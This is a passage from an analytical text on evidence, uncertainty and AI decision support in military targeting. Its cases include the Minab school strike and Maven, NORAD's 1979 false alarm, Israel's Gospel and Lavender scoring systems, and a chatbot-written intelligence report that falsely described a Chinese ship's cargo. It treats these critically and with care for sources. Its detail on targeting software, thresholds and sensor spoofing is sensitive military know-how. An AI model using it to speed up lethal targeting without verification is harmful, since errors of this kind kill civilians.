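Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, but the headquarters has no base rate for who breaks into ports. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst leave part of the evidence not assigned to any one explanation. The statistician Arthur Dempster began the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book.

Suppose the hackers work either for a state or for a criminal gang. An analyst has technical evidence that points to a state, and she considers it 60% reliable. She assigns 0.6 to "state" and the remaining 0.4 to "state or gang", meaning she doesn't know which. The theory gives two figures for each answer. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports the answer, and plausibility is the share that does not contradict it. "State" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while "gang" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. The gap between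 the two figures shows a commander how much is unknown, which a single probability of, say, 80% would not show.

Dempster's rule combines two reports by multiplying each share of belief in one by each share in the other and giving the product to the answers the two shares have in common. It discards products from shares with no answer in common and scales up the rest until they total one. One more independent report like the analyst's would raise the belief in "state" to 0.84, and a second would raise it to about 0.94. Copies of the analyst's report would raise it just as much, so people using the theory need to know where each report came from, as they do with Bayes' rule.

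In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised what became the standard objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their two probabilities for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which the doctors disagree and scales this figure up to 100%. The combined result is therefore certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

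Defenders of the theory answer that Bayes' rule gives the same result if it starts with equal odds and treats the doctors' figures as independent evidence. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, and if both are right, only the tumour remains. The result is absurd because the doctors claim they cannot be wrong. If each opinion is instead treated as 90% reliable, with the other 10% left uncommitted, the theory's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour 1%, and leaves 5% uncommitted.

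Other researchers changed the rule. Ronald Yager's version assigns the conflicting products to "don't know", which leaves 99.99% undecided in Zadeh's example. That result would frustrate a commander, but it accurately describes two experts who flatly disagree. A simpler practice is to keep Dempster's rule and display how much conflict it discarded. In Zadeh's example this is 99.99%, which would prompt anyone who saw it to check with the doctors before operating. The reliability discount answers the objection well, but someone still has to choose the 90% figure.

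### Old data and the school at Minab

None of these methods can use evidence that never reaches the calculation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

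The school building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, it became physically separate sometime between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had been visible online for years, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to the preliminary inquiry, officers at Central Command had used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

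An American intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. Nobody matched the analyst's note to the target record for the same building.

The age of a record affects how reliable it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of military buildings like this one change to civilian use each year. After ten years, a label that was certainly right at the start has an 82% chance of still being right, but it looks the same in the database as it did on the first day. Now suppose an analyst sees a painted playground in a current image, and that painted playgrounds are 50 times as common at schools as at barracks. The chance that the building is still military falls from 82% to about 8%.

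Officials had several chances to check the intelligence before the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said officials bypassed these warnings for "expediency". The Pentagon had also cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of that team reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

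AI's part is harder to establish. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included it. Officials said Maven did in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists that had taken staffs hours in earlier conflicts. Some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

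The staff's expectation seems to conflict with CNN's account that officials ignored the warnings. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one tool and the staff who assembled the final list worked in another. Staff who saw no warning in Maven might then have assumed that the data had passed a check. That would be a form of automation bias, in which people miss problems that the software does not flag, but no published evidence shows that it happened this way.

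*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the strongest case against blaming AI. Albergotti's sources said the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the new walls. Even an internet search might have prevented the strike, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

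This persuasively explains where the error came from, but it explains less about why the error survived until the launch, which later accounts link to overreliance on Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are consistent if people wrote the original list and software selected from it. In that case, the false target came from people rather than AI, though AI may have helped select it for the shorter list.

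Nobody outside the inquiry yet knows whether an algorithm raised the school's priority, whether a language model read any of the records, or whether anyone requested an automated comparison of images. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently chose the school. The Pentagon has not published its findings. In October 2026, The Straits Times's *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A United Nations fact-finding mission has concluded that the United States did not do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

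Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to rule the target out and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of later Bloomberg reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new open sources on where civilians are, and AI checks of what a building is used for. It also reports that some defence officials and experts still see a high chance of a repeat of the school strike.

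Whether these functions would have saved the school depends on which data they can read. A check for contradictions within the main database would have found none at Minab, because the 2019 note was not in that database. A check against current images or business listings could have found the school.

The number of false alarms matters too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 58 targets, including 8 of the wrong ones, and miss the other 2. The check is very useful if staff investigate all 58. If they dismiss the flags because most are false alarms, they will repeat what officials reportedly did with the earlier warnings. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the real rates.

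### An exercise record taken for an attack

A record that was false from the start can also cause trouble if it loses the label marking it as false. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile attack scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. American air defence aircraft took off in response. According to a US diplomatic account from the time, cited by Eurasia Review, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

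The recording was convincing because its makers had designed it to look like an attack. A realistic recording fills the screen just as a real attack would, so the screen is weak evidence if a recording might be running. Warning satellites and radars provided a separate check because they observed the sky directly, and they showed no missiles. At Minab, evidence that could have corrected the record also existed, but the process that approved the target didn't include it.

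NORAD later moved such testing to a separate facility. Separating exercises from operations is harder with today's AI tools, since an army may use the same assistant and document store for both. Eurasia Review recommends that exercise material keep its label through every summary, export and exchange between countries, and that software never upgrade a report to verified intelligence if its origin has been lost. Training tools should have permissions that expire and do not let them authorise real operations.

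A headquarters that applied this rule strictly would ignore every unlabelled report, including a real warning that had lost its label, for example because a damaged network delivered only part of the message. It would be safer to show an unlabelled report to the duty officer at once, marked as unverified, and keep it out of automatic calculations until someone has contacted its source.

### Decoys and spoofed sensors

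In war, an enemy usually tries to deceive the staff, though nobody was doing so at Minab or NORAD. A decoy can deceive them even when every sensor works perfectly. An inflatable launcher has the outline of a real one, so a computer vision program that detects that outline has made no technical mistake.

Suppose an enemy has 10 real launchers and 30 inflatable ones, and the program detects 90% of each. Only a quarter of its detections are real. More photographs hardly help, because three satellites that photograph the same balloon are in effect one source. A sensor that measures something else is more useful. If a heat sensor responds to 80% of real launchers and 20% of decoys, a positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a detected launcher is real from 25% to 57%. The enemy can respond by putting heaters in the decoys, which brings the ratio back towards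 1, so a ratio measured in last year's trials may be wrong this year.

Jamming and spoofing attack the sensor's signal. A jammer drowns the signal in noise, and the operator usually notices the loss, as the pilots did near the fictional air base. Spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one. A spoofed satellite navigation receiver can report a precise but wrong position, and a ship can broadcast false coordinates through the tracking system that merchant vessels use. Neither leaves a gap in the data for the software to flag.

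The usual defence is to compare the signal with something the attacker does not control. An aircraft's inertial navigation system estimates position from the aircraft's own movements, without any outside signal, so a sudden disagreement with the satellite position is suspicious. A radar or a photograph can provide the same check on the ship's broadcast. Such comparisons catch large jumps more easily than small errors, because sensors always disagree a little, even when nobody is interfering with them.

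A capable enemy will also try to make the false evidence agree. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion at Calais, so they used dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents who reported to German intelligence. A German officer with a perfect provenance system would have traced these reports to three different origins (a photograph, a radio intercept and an agent), even though the Allies had arranged all three.

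## Ranking threats by score

Once a headquarters has an assessment of each threat, it has to decide which to deal with first. Software usually gives each threat a score and sorts the list from highest to lowest. Different formulas can put different threats at the top, even when they use the same reports.

### How a list gets its order

A common formula multiplies the probability of harm by the size of the harm to give the expected loss, which is the average loss over many similar cases. The table applies this formula to the five issues at the fictional headquarters, with losses on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, except for the ship's 14%, which comes from the earlier calculation with one informant.

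| Issue | Harmful event | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia drones | They attack a local post | 0.40 | 30 | 12.0 |
| Missile launchers | They fire | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Port | Hackers shut it down | 0.20 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Air base | Jamming grounds the aircraft | 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Merchant ship | It delivers weapons parts | 0.14 | 20 | 2.8 |

The drones rank first by a small margin. If an analyst put the chance of a missile launch at 14% instead of 10%, the launchers would score 12.6 and lead the list, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 10% from 14%.

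When staff have no good estimate of a probability, they often add up warning signs instead. A ship might get three points for switching off its tracking signal, two for a recent change of name and two for an unknown owner, for a total of 7. It would then rank above a second ship that got 6 points because an informant saw weapons in its hold. But the first ship may have been sold, which could explain both the new name and the unknown owner, so the sum may count one innocent event twice.

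A learned classifier works out the weights from records of objects that people have already labelled hostile or harmless. It finds the features that best separate the two groups, then scores each new object by how closely it resembles the hostile ones. Users choose a threshold, and the software raises an alert for every object that scores above it. The classifier can use thousands of features, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the labels.

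Air defence crews also need to know how much time they have. A missile 150 km away that flies at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 150 seconds. An aircraft 60 km away at 200 metres per second takes 300 seconds, so a list sorted by distance would put the aircraft first even though the missile arrives sooner. If the crew needs two minutes to intercept the missile, it has 30 seconds to decide. Ranking by urgency alone works poorly when some threats could do far more harm than others, because a minor threat due in ten minutes would rank above a disastrous one due in an hour.

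### What the list leaves out

All of these formulas score one threat at a time, so they can miss a shared cause. In the fictional case, the software did not link the jamming to the launchers' departure. Suppose the timing of these two events is four times as likely if a launch is coming as if it is not. The odds of a launch then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%, and the expected loss rises from 9 to about 28, more than twice the drones' score. Software that scores the launchers only on reports filed under "launchers" will still rank them second.

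Other threats have separate causes but do more damage together. Suppose the port handles the ammunition that local posts need against drones. A port shutdown or a drone attack alone would do 30 points of damage, but both at once would do 100 instead of 60. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 8%, and the extra 40 points add 3.2 to the combined expected loss of 18. If the hackers will shut the port only during a drone attack, the chance of both is 20%, and the extra points add 8. Neither the port's score nor the drones' score includes this added loss.

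Software can look for combinations of issues, but their number grows quickly. Five issues form 10 pairs, while 100 issues form 4,950. Most apparent links between them will be coincidences.

A threat that nobody has listed, such as a submarine that no sensor has detected, gets no score. The ranking can make this worse, because a squadron sent to the top-ranked threat brings back more information about that threat. A headquarters can reserve some of its surveillance for places that rank low or not at all, but this is a hard choice for a commander with one squadron.

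### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid exact numbers by sorting probability and loss into bands. A typical risk matrix has five bands on each axis and multiplies the two band numbers to give a score from 1 to 25. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, as it does here with five equal bands on each axis.

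| | Probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threat | 0.19 (band 1) | 79 (band 4) | 4 | 15.0 |
| Second threat | 0.21 (band 2) | 41 (band 3) | 6 | 8.6 |

The second threat has the higher score, although its expected loss is little more than half as large. Its probability is only slightly higher but falls one band up, while its loss is much lower but falls only one band down. A threat can even have twice the score of another and a lower expected loss. For example, a threat with probability 0.21 and loss 81 scores 10 and has an expected loss of 17.0, while one with probability 0.19 and loss 99 scores 5 and has an expected loss of 18.8.

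Cox calculated that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. He also found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many military threats fit this pattern. Jamming, for example, is far more common than missile attacks but seldom kills anyone.

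Defenders of matrices reply that the exact probabilities in such examples seldom exist. An analyst who cannot choose between 19% and 21% may still be able to call an event unlikely. A matrix also lets specialists in shipping, missiles and computer networks put their problems on one page and argue about where each belongs. Cox himself recommended using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, rather than banning them.

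Better bands can remove some of the errors. In 2012 the risk analyst E. S. Levine proposed logarithmic axes, where the values in each band are a fixed multiple of those in the band below. Suppose that multiple is ten, and users add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. A threat that scores at least two points more than another always has the larger expected loss, provided both are in the right bands. If the scores differ by only one point, the lower-scoring threat can still have the larger expected loss, by a factor of up to ten.

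The defence of scoring works well when an organisation is sorting risks into broad groups for planning. It is weaker for the fictional headquarters, which sends its only squadron to the threat that ranks highest.

### National risk registers

Governments use matrices to compare dangers as different as floods and terrorist attacks. Britain's National Risk Register of 2023 placed 89 risks on a five-by-five grid. Its likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and each boundary is about five times the one below, much as Levine recommended.

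The register describes each risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", so the accuracy of its ranking depends on the accuracy of the scenarios. The 2017 edition rated pandemic influenza as a very severe risk but put the deaths from a new infectious disease at up to 100. Covid-19 belonged to a category on the list, but it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, far more than in the scenario for that category.

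The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the government for relying too heavily on a single influenza scenario and taking too little account of how risks affect each other. Scoring risks on a finer scale would not have corrected either fault.

One failure does not show that the register ranks risks badly in general, and a fair test would take a long time. An event with a 1% chance of happening within five years will most likely not happen in that period, and analysts would then learn almost nothing about whether 1% was right. Cyber security teams receive enough alerts each day to learn much faster whether their scores are right.

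### Rare threats and false alarms

Suppose a classifier monitors 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are hostile. It flags 90% of the hostile objects and 1% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 1,890 alerts, or 48%, are right, because the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects and there are 99 of those for every hostile one. If only 100 of the objects were hostile, about 8% of the same classifier's alerts would be right.

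Checking the 1,890 alerts would take 63 hours at two minutes each. Users could raise the threshold to reduce the work. If the classifier then caught 70% of the hostile objects and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the rest, it would produce 898 alerts, 78% of them correct, but it would miss 300 hostile objects instead of 100. Checking the alerts more carefully would not find the missed objects, because the classifier did not flag them. At the original threshold, staff who inspected unflagged objects at random would have to look at about 980 on average to find one hostile object.

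Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, 20 of every million log entries belong to an attack. Even if a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless entry in 100,000, an error rate that few detectors of any kind come near, a third of its alerts are false.

Security teams triage such alerts, sorting them by urgency. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic interviewed about twenty people who work in security operations centres. The interviewees said most alarms were false, but many of these alarms had correctly detected something harmless, such as an administrator running an unusual but legitimate program. A more sensitive detector would not help with these alarms, because the analyst needs to know who ran the program and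 why.

Analysts who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In 2013, hackers stole 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Its security software had detected the malware and raised alerts, and a monitoring team in India had passed them to the company's headquarters, where staff did not act in time. Alert fatigue may explain the delay, but the staff may have had other reasons for waiting.

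Better ranking can reduce the load. *NoDoze* (2019), by Wajih Ul Hassan and colleagues, scored each alert by how unusual the whole chain of events around it was, rather than by the event that triggered it. In a test at a company, the method cut false alarms by 84% and saved an estimated 90 hours of analysts' work a week. The same idea could have helped the fictional headquarters connect the jamming with the launchers. But an attacker who knows the method can try to make every step look ordinary.

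### Israel's Gospel

Israel has used software to list buildings and people to attack in Gaza, especially in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. One program, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures, and another, Lavender, rates people. The Israeli military has not given outsiders access to its systems (Sylvia, 2025), so much of what is known comes from anonymous officers.

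Gospel uses surveillance data to generate lists of targets. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the lists include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to pressure Hamas through the population.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 new targets a day in May 2021, compared with 50 a year at times in the past. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes him and an official who said that the army had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members in earlier operations. Part of the increase may therefore come from a broader definition of a target rather than from the AI.

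The magazine's sources also say that each target file contains an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill, and that an order called "Collateral Damage 5" authorises attacks on every target where the estimate is five or fewer. Raising this limit makes more targets available without any new intelligence about them.

One source from the targeting centre said staff felt they were judged by how many targets they generated. This would encourage them to approve doubtful cases. The military says Gospel has helped it find enemies quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call the system unproven at best. Counting targets cannot settle this, since a list can grow quickly even if its entries are wrong.

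### Israel's Lavender

Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by +972 Magazine and Local Call (republished by Transcend Media Service as *‘Lavender’*, 2024). The system uses surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". Its examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, although many civilians also change phones and addresses during a war.

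Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the program a group of known or suspected militants and a much larger unlabelled group, and it picks out people in the second group who resemble the first. The method suits cases where nobody has a reliable list of civilians, but without such a list it is hard to measure how many civilians the program wrongly selects. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America found a similar gap in Gospel's training data after the 2021 war, because the military had discarded intelligence on sites that analysts had rejected as targets.

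The labels may also have been wrong. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. A program trained on their phone records would tend to give other civil defence workers high ratings, even if it calculated those ratings accurately.

Officers set the threshold rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list had 37,000 names, but one officer said the number changed constantly with the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold. The system then selected more police officers and civil defence workers.

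About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. If the 90% rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That is about 0.16% of the people in Gaza who were not militants, but even a low false-alarm rate produces thousands of errors in a population this large.

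The 90% accuracy figure applies only to the threshold at which staff took the sample. If a list of 20,000 names is 90% accurate and a lower threshold adds 17,000 names that are 60% accurate, the accuracy of the whole list falls to 76%. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, there would be 33,300 of them, more than the roughly 30,000 Hamas members that Israel estimated were in Gaza. The difference might arise because Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, or because membership was defined loosely.

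The sources said that the only required check on junior suspects was whether they were men. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name. This check cannot catch the mistake the officer considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

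Some officers defended this approach. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that junior militants did not justify the time a full investigation takes and that the army had to accept some errors. Grief can distort a soldier's judgement, but the first officer did not compare the mechanism with the army's earlier practice, in which officers cross-checked the evidence on each person before approving an attack.

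The Israeli military rejects much of this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military denied having a kill list and told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet. The military says its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that every target is legitimate.

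There is stronger evidence for the ratings than for the error rate and the 20-second checks, which rest on the officers' testimony. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds people who resemble known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. The military's statement about its rules could be true even if officers did not follow them. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name, and which intelligence they opened, could show whether they did the required checks.

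## Summaries written by language models

A ranked list of threats does not give the reasons for their order, so a commander also needs a written summary. Language models now write some of these summaries. During the war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that summarises the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. The command's chief data and AI officer said four or five people used to spend hours on this. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* takes these figures from an interview with DefenseScoop, which reported no independent check of them. Another tool picked out and summarised State Department cables about access to bases and airspace, but the commander cannot tell from such a summary which cables the tool left out.

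### From question to brief

Suppose the duty officer at the fictional headquarters asks whether the merchant ship is carrying weapons parts. Most systems first search the reports, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The software cuts the 200 reports into passages, turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the reports yield 600 passages and the software retrieves 30, the model does not receive the other 570.

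The model then selects what seems relevant, compresses it into a few sentences and puts the result in the headquarters' standard format. The table shows these steps for one invented set of reports.

| Step | Text about the ship | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | An informant says the ship may carry weapons parts. His last report was wrong. A port agent saw crates labelled as pump parts. A navy analyst thinks the voyage is routine trade. | |
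| Retrieval | An informant says the ship may carry weapons parts. His last report was wrong. A port agent saw crates labelled as pump parts. | The navy analyst's note didn't mention weapons, so the search missed it |
| Selection | An informant says the ship may carry weapons parts. A port agent saw crates labelled as pump parts. | The warning about the informant has gone |
| Compression | The ship may carry weapons parts in crates labelled as pump parts. | Two separate reports have become one claim |
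| Formatting | The ship is carrying weapons parts disguised as pump parts. | "May" has become "is", and a label has become a disguise |

Each change looks like ordinary editing, and the last of the five versions is the clearest. But the port agent's report, which was mild evidence that the cargo was harmless, now seems to support the accusation.

Small losses at each step also add up. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of keeping a warning, the warning reaches the commander only 41% of the time.

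### The standard for intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies have rules against most of these changes. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. It also defines probability words.

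| Term in ICD 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

With one informant, the earlier calculation gave a 14% chance that the ship carries weapons parts, which is "very unlikely" on this scale. The scale excludes "may" because the word fits 14% and 80% equally well. Analysts must also state their confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. The directive forbids putting confidence and probability in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

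A version that met the standard might read: "It is very unlikely that the ship carries weapons parts. We have low confidence in this judgement, which depends on one informant whose last report was wrong. A navy analyst considers the voyage routine." This is more than three times as long as the last line of the earlier table. A model that has to fit five issues on one page will tend to cut the words that the directive requires.

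Human editors have made the same cuts. In October 2002 a classified US estimate contained the sentence "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out in 2004 that the public version left out "We judge that". The public version also reduced the State Department's dissent about Iraq's nuclear programme to the statement that "most analysts" held the majority view.

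Reducing several estimates to one number can also hide dissent. Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) reports that before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. The midpoint is 67.5%, or "likely" in ICD 203's terms. A president who saw only that figure would not know that some officials thought bin Laden was probably somewhere else.

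A language model can use the directive's terms without following its method. For example, it can write "very likely" because the phrase is common in such documents, without having estimated a probability between 80% and 95%.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the case for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

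An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government holdings and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

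The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to Ynetnews, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told the network that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Keating points out that the published account also leaves open exactly how the analyst used the AI and how officials discovered the error. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters answered CNN's questions.

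These gaps make it hard to say which safeguard would have worked. If the chatbot named an item that was not on the manifest, a link from each claim to its source would have exposed the mistake. If the item was real but had ordinary industrial uses, as many pumps and valves do, the link would have led to a real entry, and only a specialist in nuclear equipment would have seen the problem. The chatbot may also have connected a harmless cargo with an intercepted conversation about something else.

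One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding, and Beijing might only have protested. Even so, the United States came close to using force against another nuclear power's ship because of a document that nobody had properly checked.

### Why the official format mattered

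Readers would have known the answer came from a chatbot if the analyst had forwarded it unchanged. But a standard intelligence report looks like the documents that, according to Ynetnews, decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

A correct format used to be weak evidence of a report's quality, because producing it took time and training. Suppose that 90% of well-founded reports once arrived in the correct format, compared with 30% of badly founded ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who gave a report an even chance of being sound could raise that to 75% on seeing the correct format. If software now puts every report in that format, the ratio is 1 and the chance should stay at 50%. Readers who don't know about the software will still treat the format as evidence of quality.

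ICD 203 requires analysts to describe both the sources and the methods behind a judgement. A sentence saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and that no specialist had confirmed this, might have prompted the check before any aircraft took off. But officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it, and that parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

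One of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated case of false AI output. Several veteran intelligence officials said AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit a case in which the software saved time on writing and nobody used that time for checking.

### Leading questions

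A summary also depends on what the user asks for. Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, became US Central Command's first AI adviser in 2023. Fox News' *Pentagon moving to ensure human control* reported that the command hoped at the time to use AI to narrow down suspicious shipments around Iran by learning what normal traffic looked like.

In an interview published on the night of the November 2026 midterm elections, Moore gave an example of how such a search can go wrong. A member of the military becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby is linked to military activity. He asks the AI to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds he has 15,000 items that seem to support him, but the house may still be entirely the wrong target. This version comes from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet that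 took it from the Fars news agency. Both have reasons to present American targeting in a bad light, so the emphasis may not be Moore's, but the reasoning is sound.

The AI in this example does not need to invent evidence. Suppose the system holds a million records of vehicles, visits and phone calls in the district, and 1.5% of them, or 15,000, would look suspicious to somebody who already suspected the house. A search about the bakery across the road might produce nearly as many, since the same truck drives past it. Many of the items may also repeat one original source.

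An analyst can test this by running the same search on ten ordinary houses. If the search returns an average of 14,800 items per house, the suspected house's 15,000 means almost nothing, but if the average is 200, the difference would be worth investigating.

Another remedy comes from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), in which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer advised analysts to write down several explanations and look for evidence that separates them. He wrote that a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps to decide which illness it is. For the house, it would help to ask what evidence the system should contain if a plumber owns the truck, and to check whether it is there.

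Moore advises examining the chain of evidence and independent sources before the final decision, according to Young Journalists Club. He also said in October 2026 that the speed of AI should give people more time for judgement rather than replace it.

### What experiments have measured

Most experiments on these faults have used civilian documents and models older than those now in service. The percentages they report are therefore a poor guide to how often today's systems fail, but the experiments do show which kinds of error to look for.

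Models can miss information when the question and the document use different words. For *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text. For example, a model asked which character had been to Dresden had to find the sentence saying that one of them lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. With texts of about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the other two, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. At the fictional headquarters, a model asked about missile launchers could miss a report of "long vehicles under nets" for the same reason.

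Summaries written by language models can also easily omit differences between sources. Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues, in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2024), collected 245 news stories with ten articles on each and asked models to summarise the points on which the articles differed. GPT-4 covered less than 40% of those points on average.

A second model may not reliably find what the first left out. *AbsenceBench* (2025), by Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues, tested a simpler version of this task. Models received an original text and a copy with parts removed, and had to list the missing parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, although the texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens. Software that compares two texts line by line would find every gap in this test, but it would not work on a summary, which is supposed to leave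 things out.

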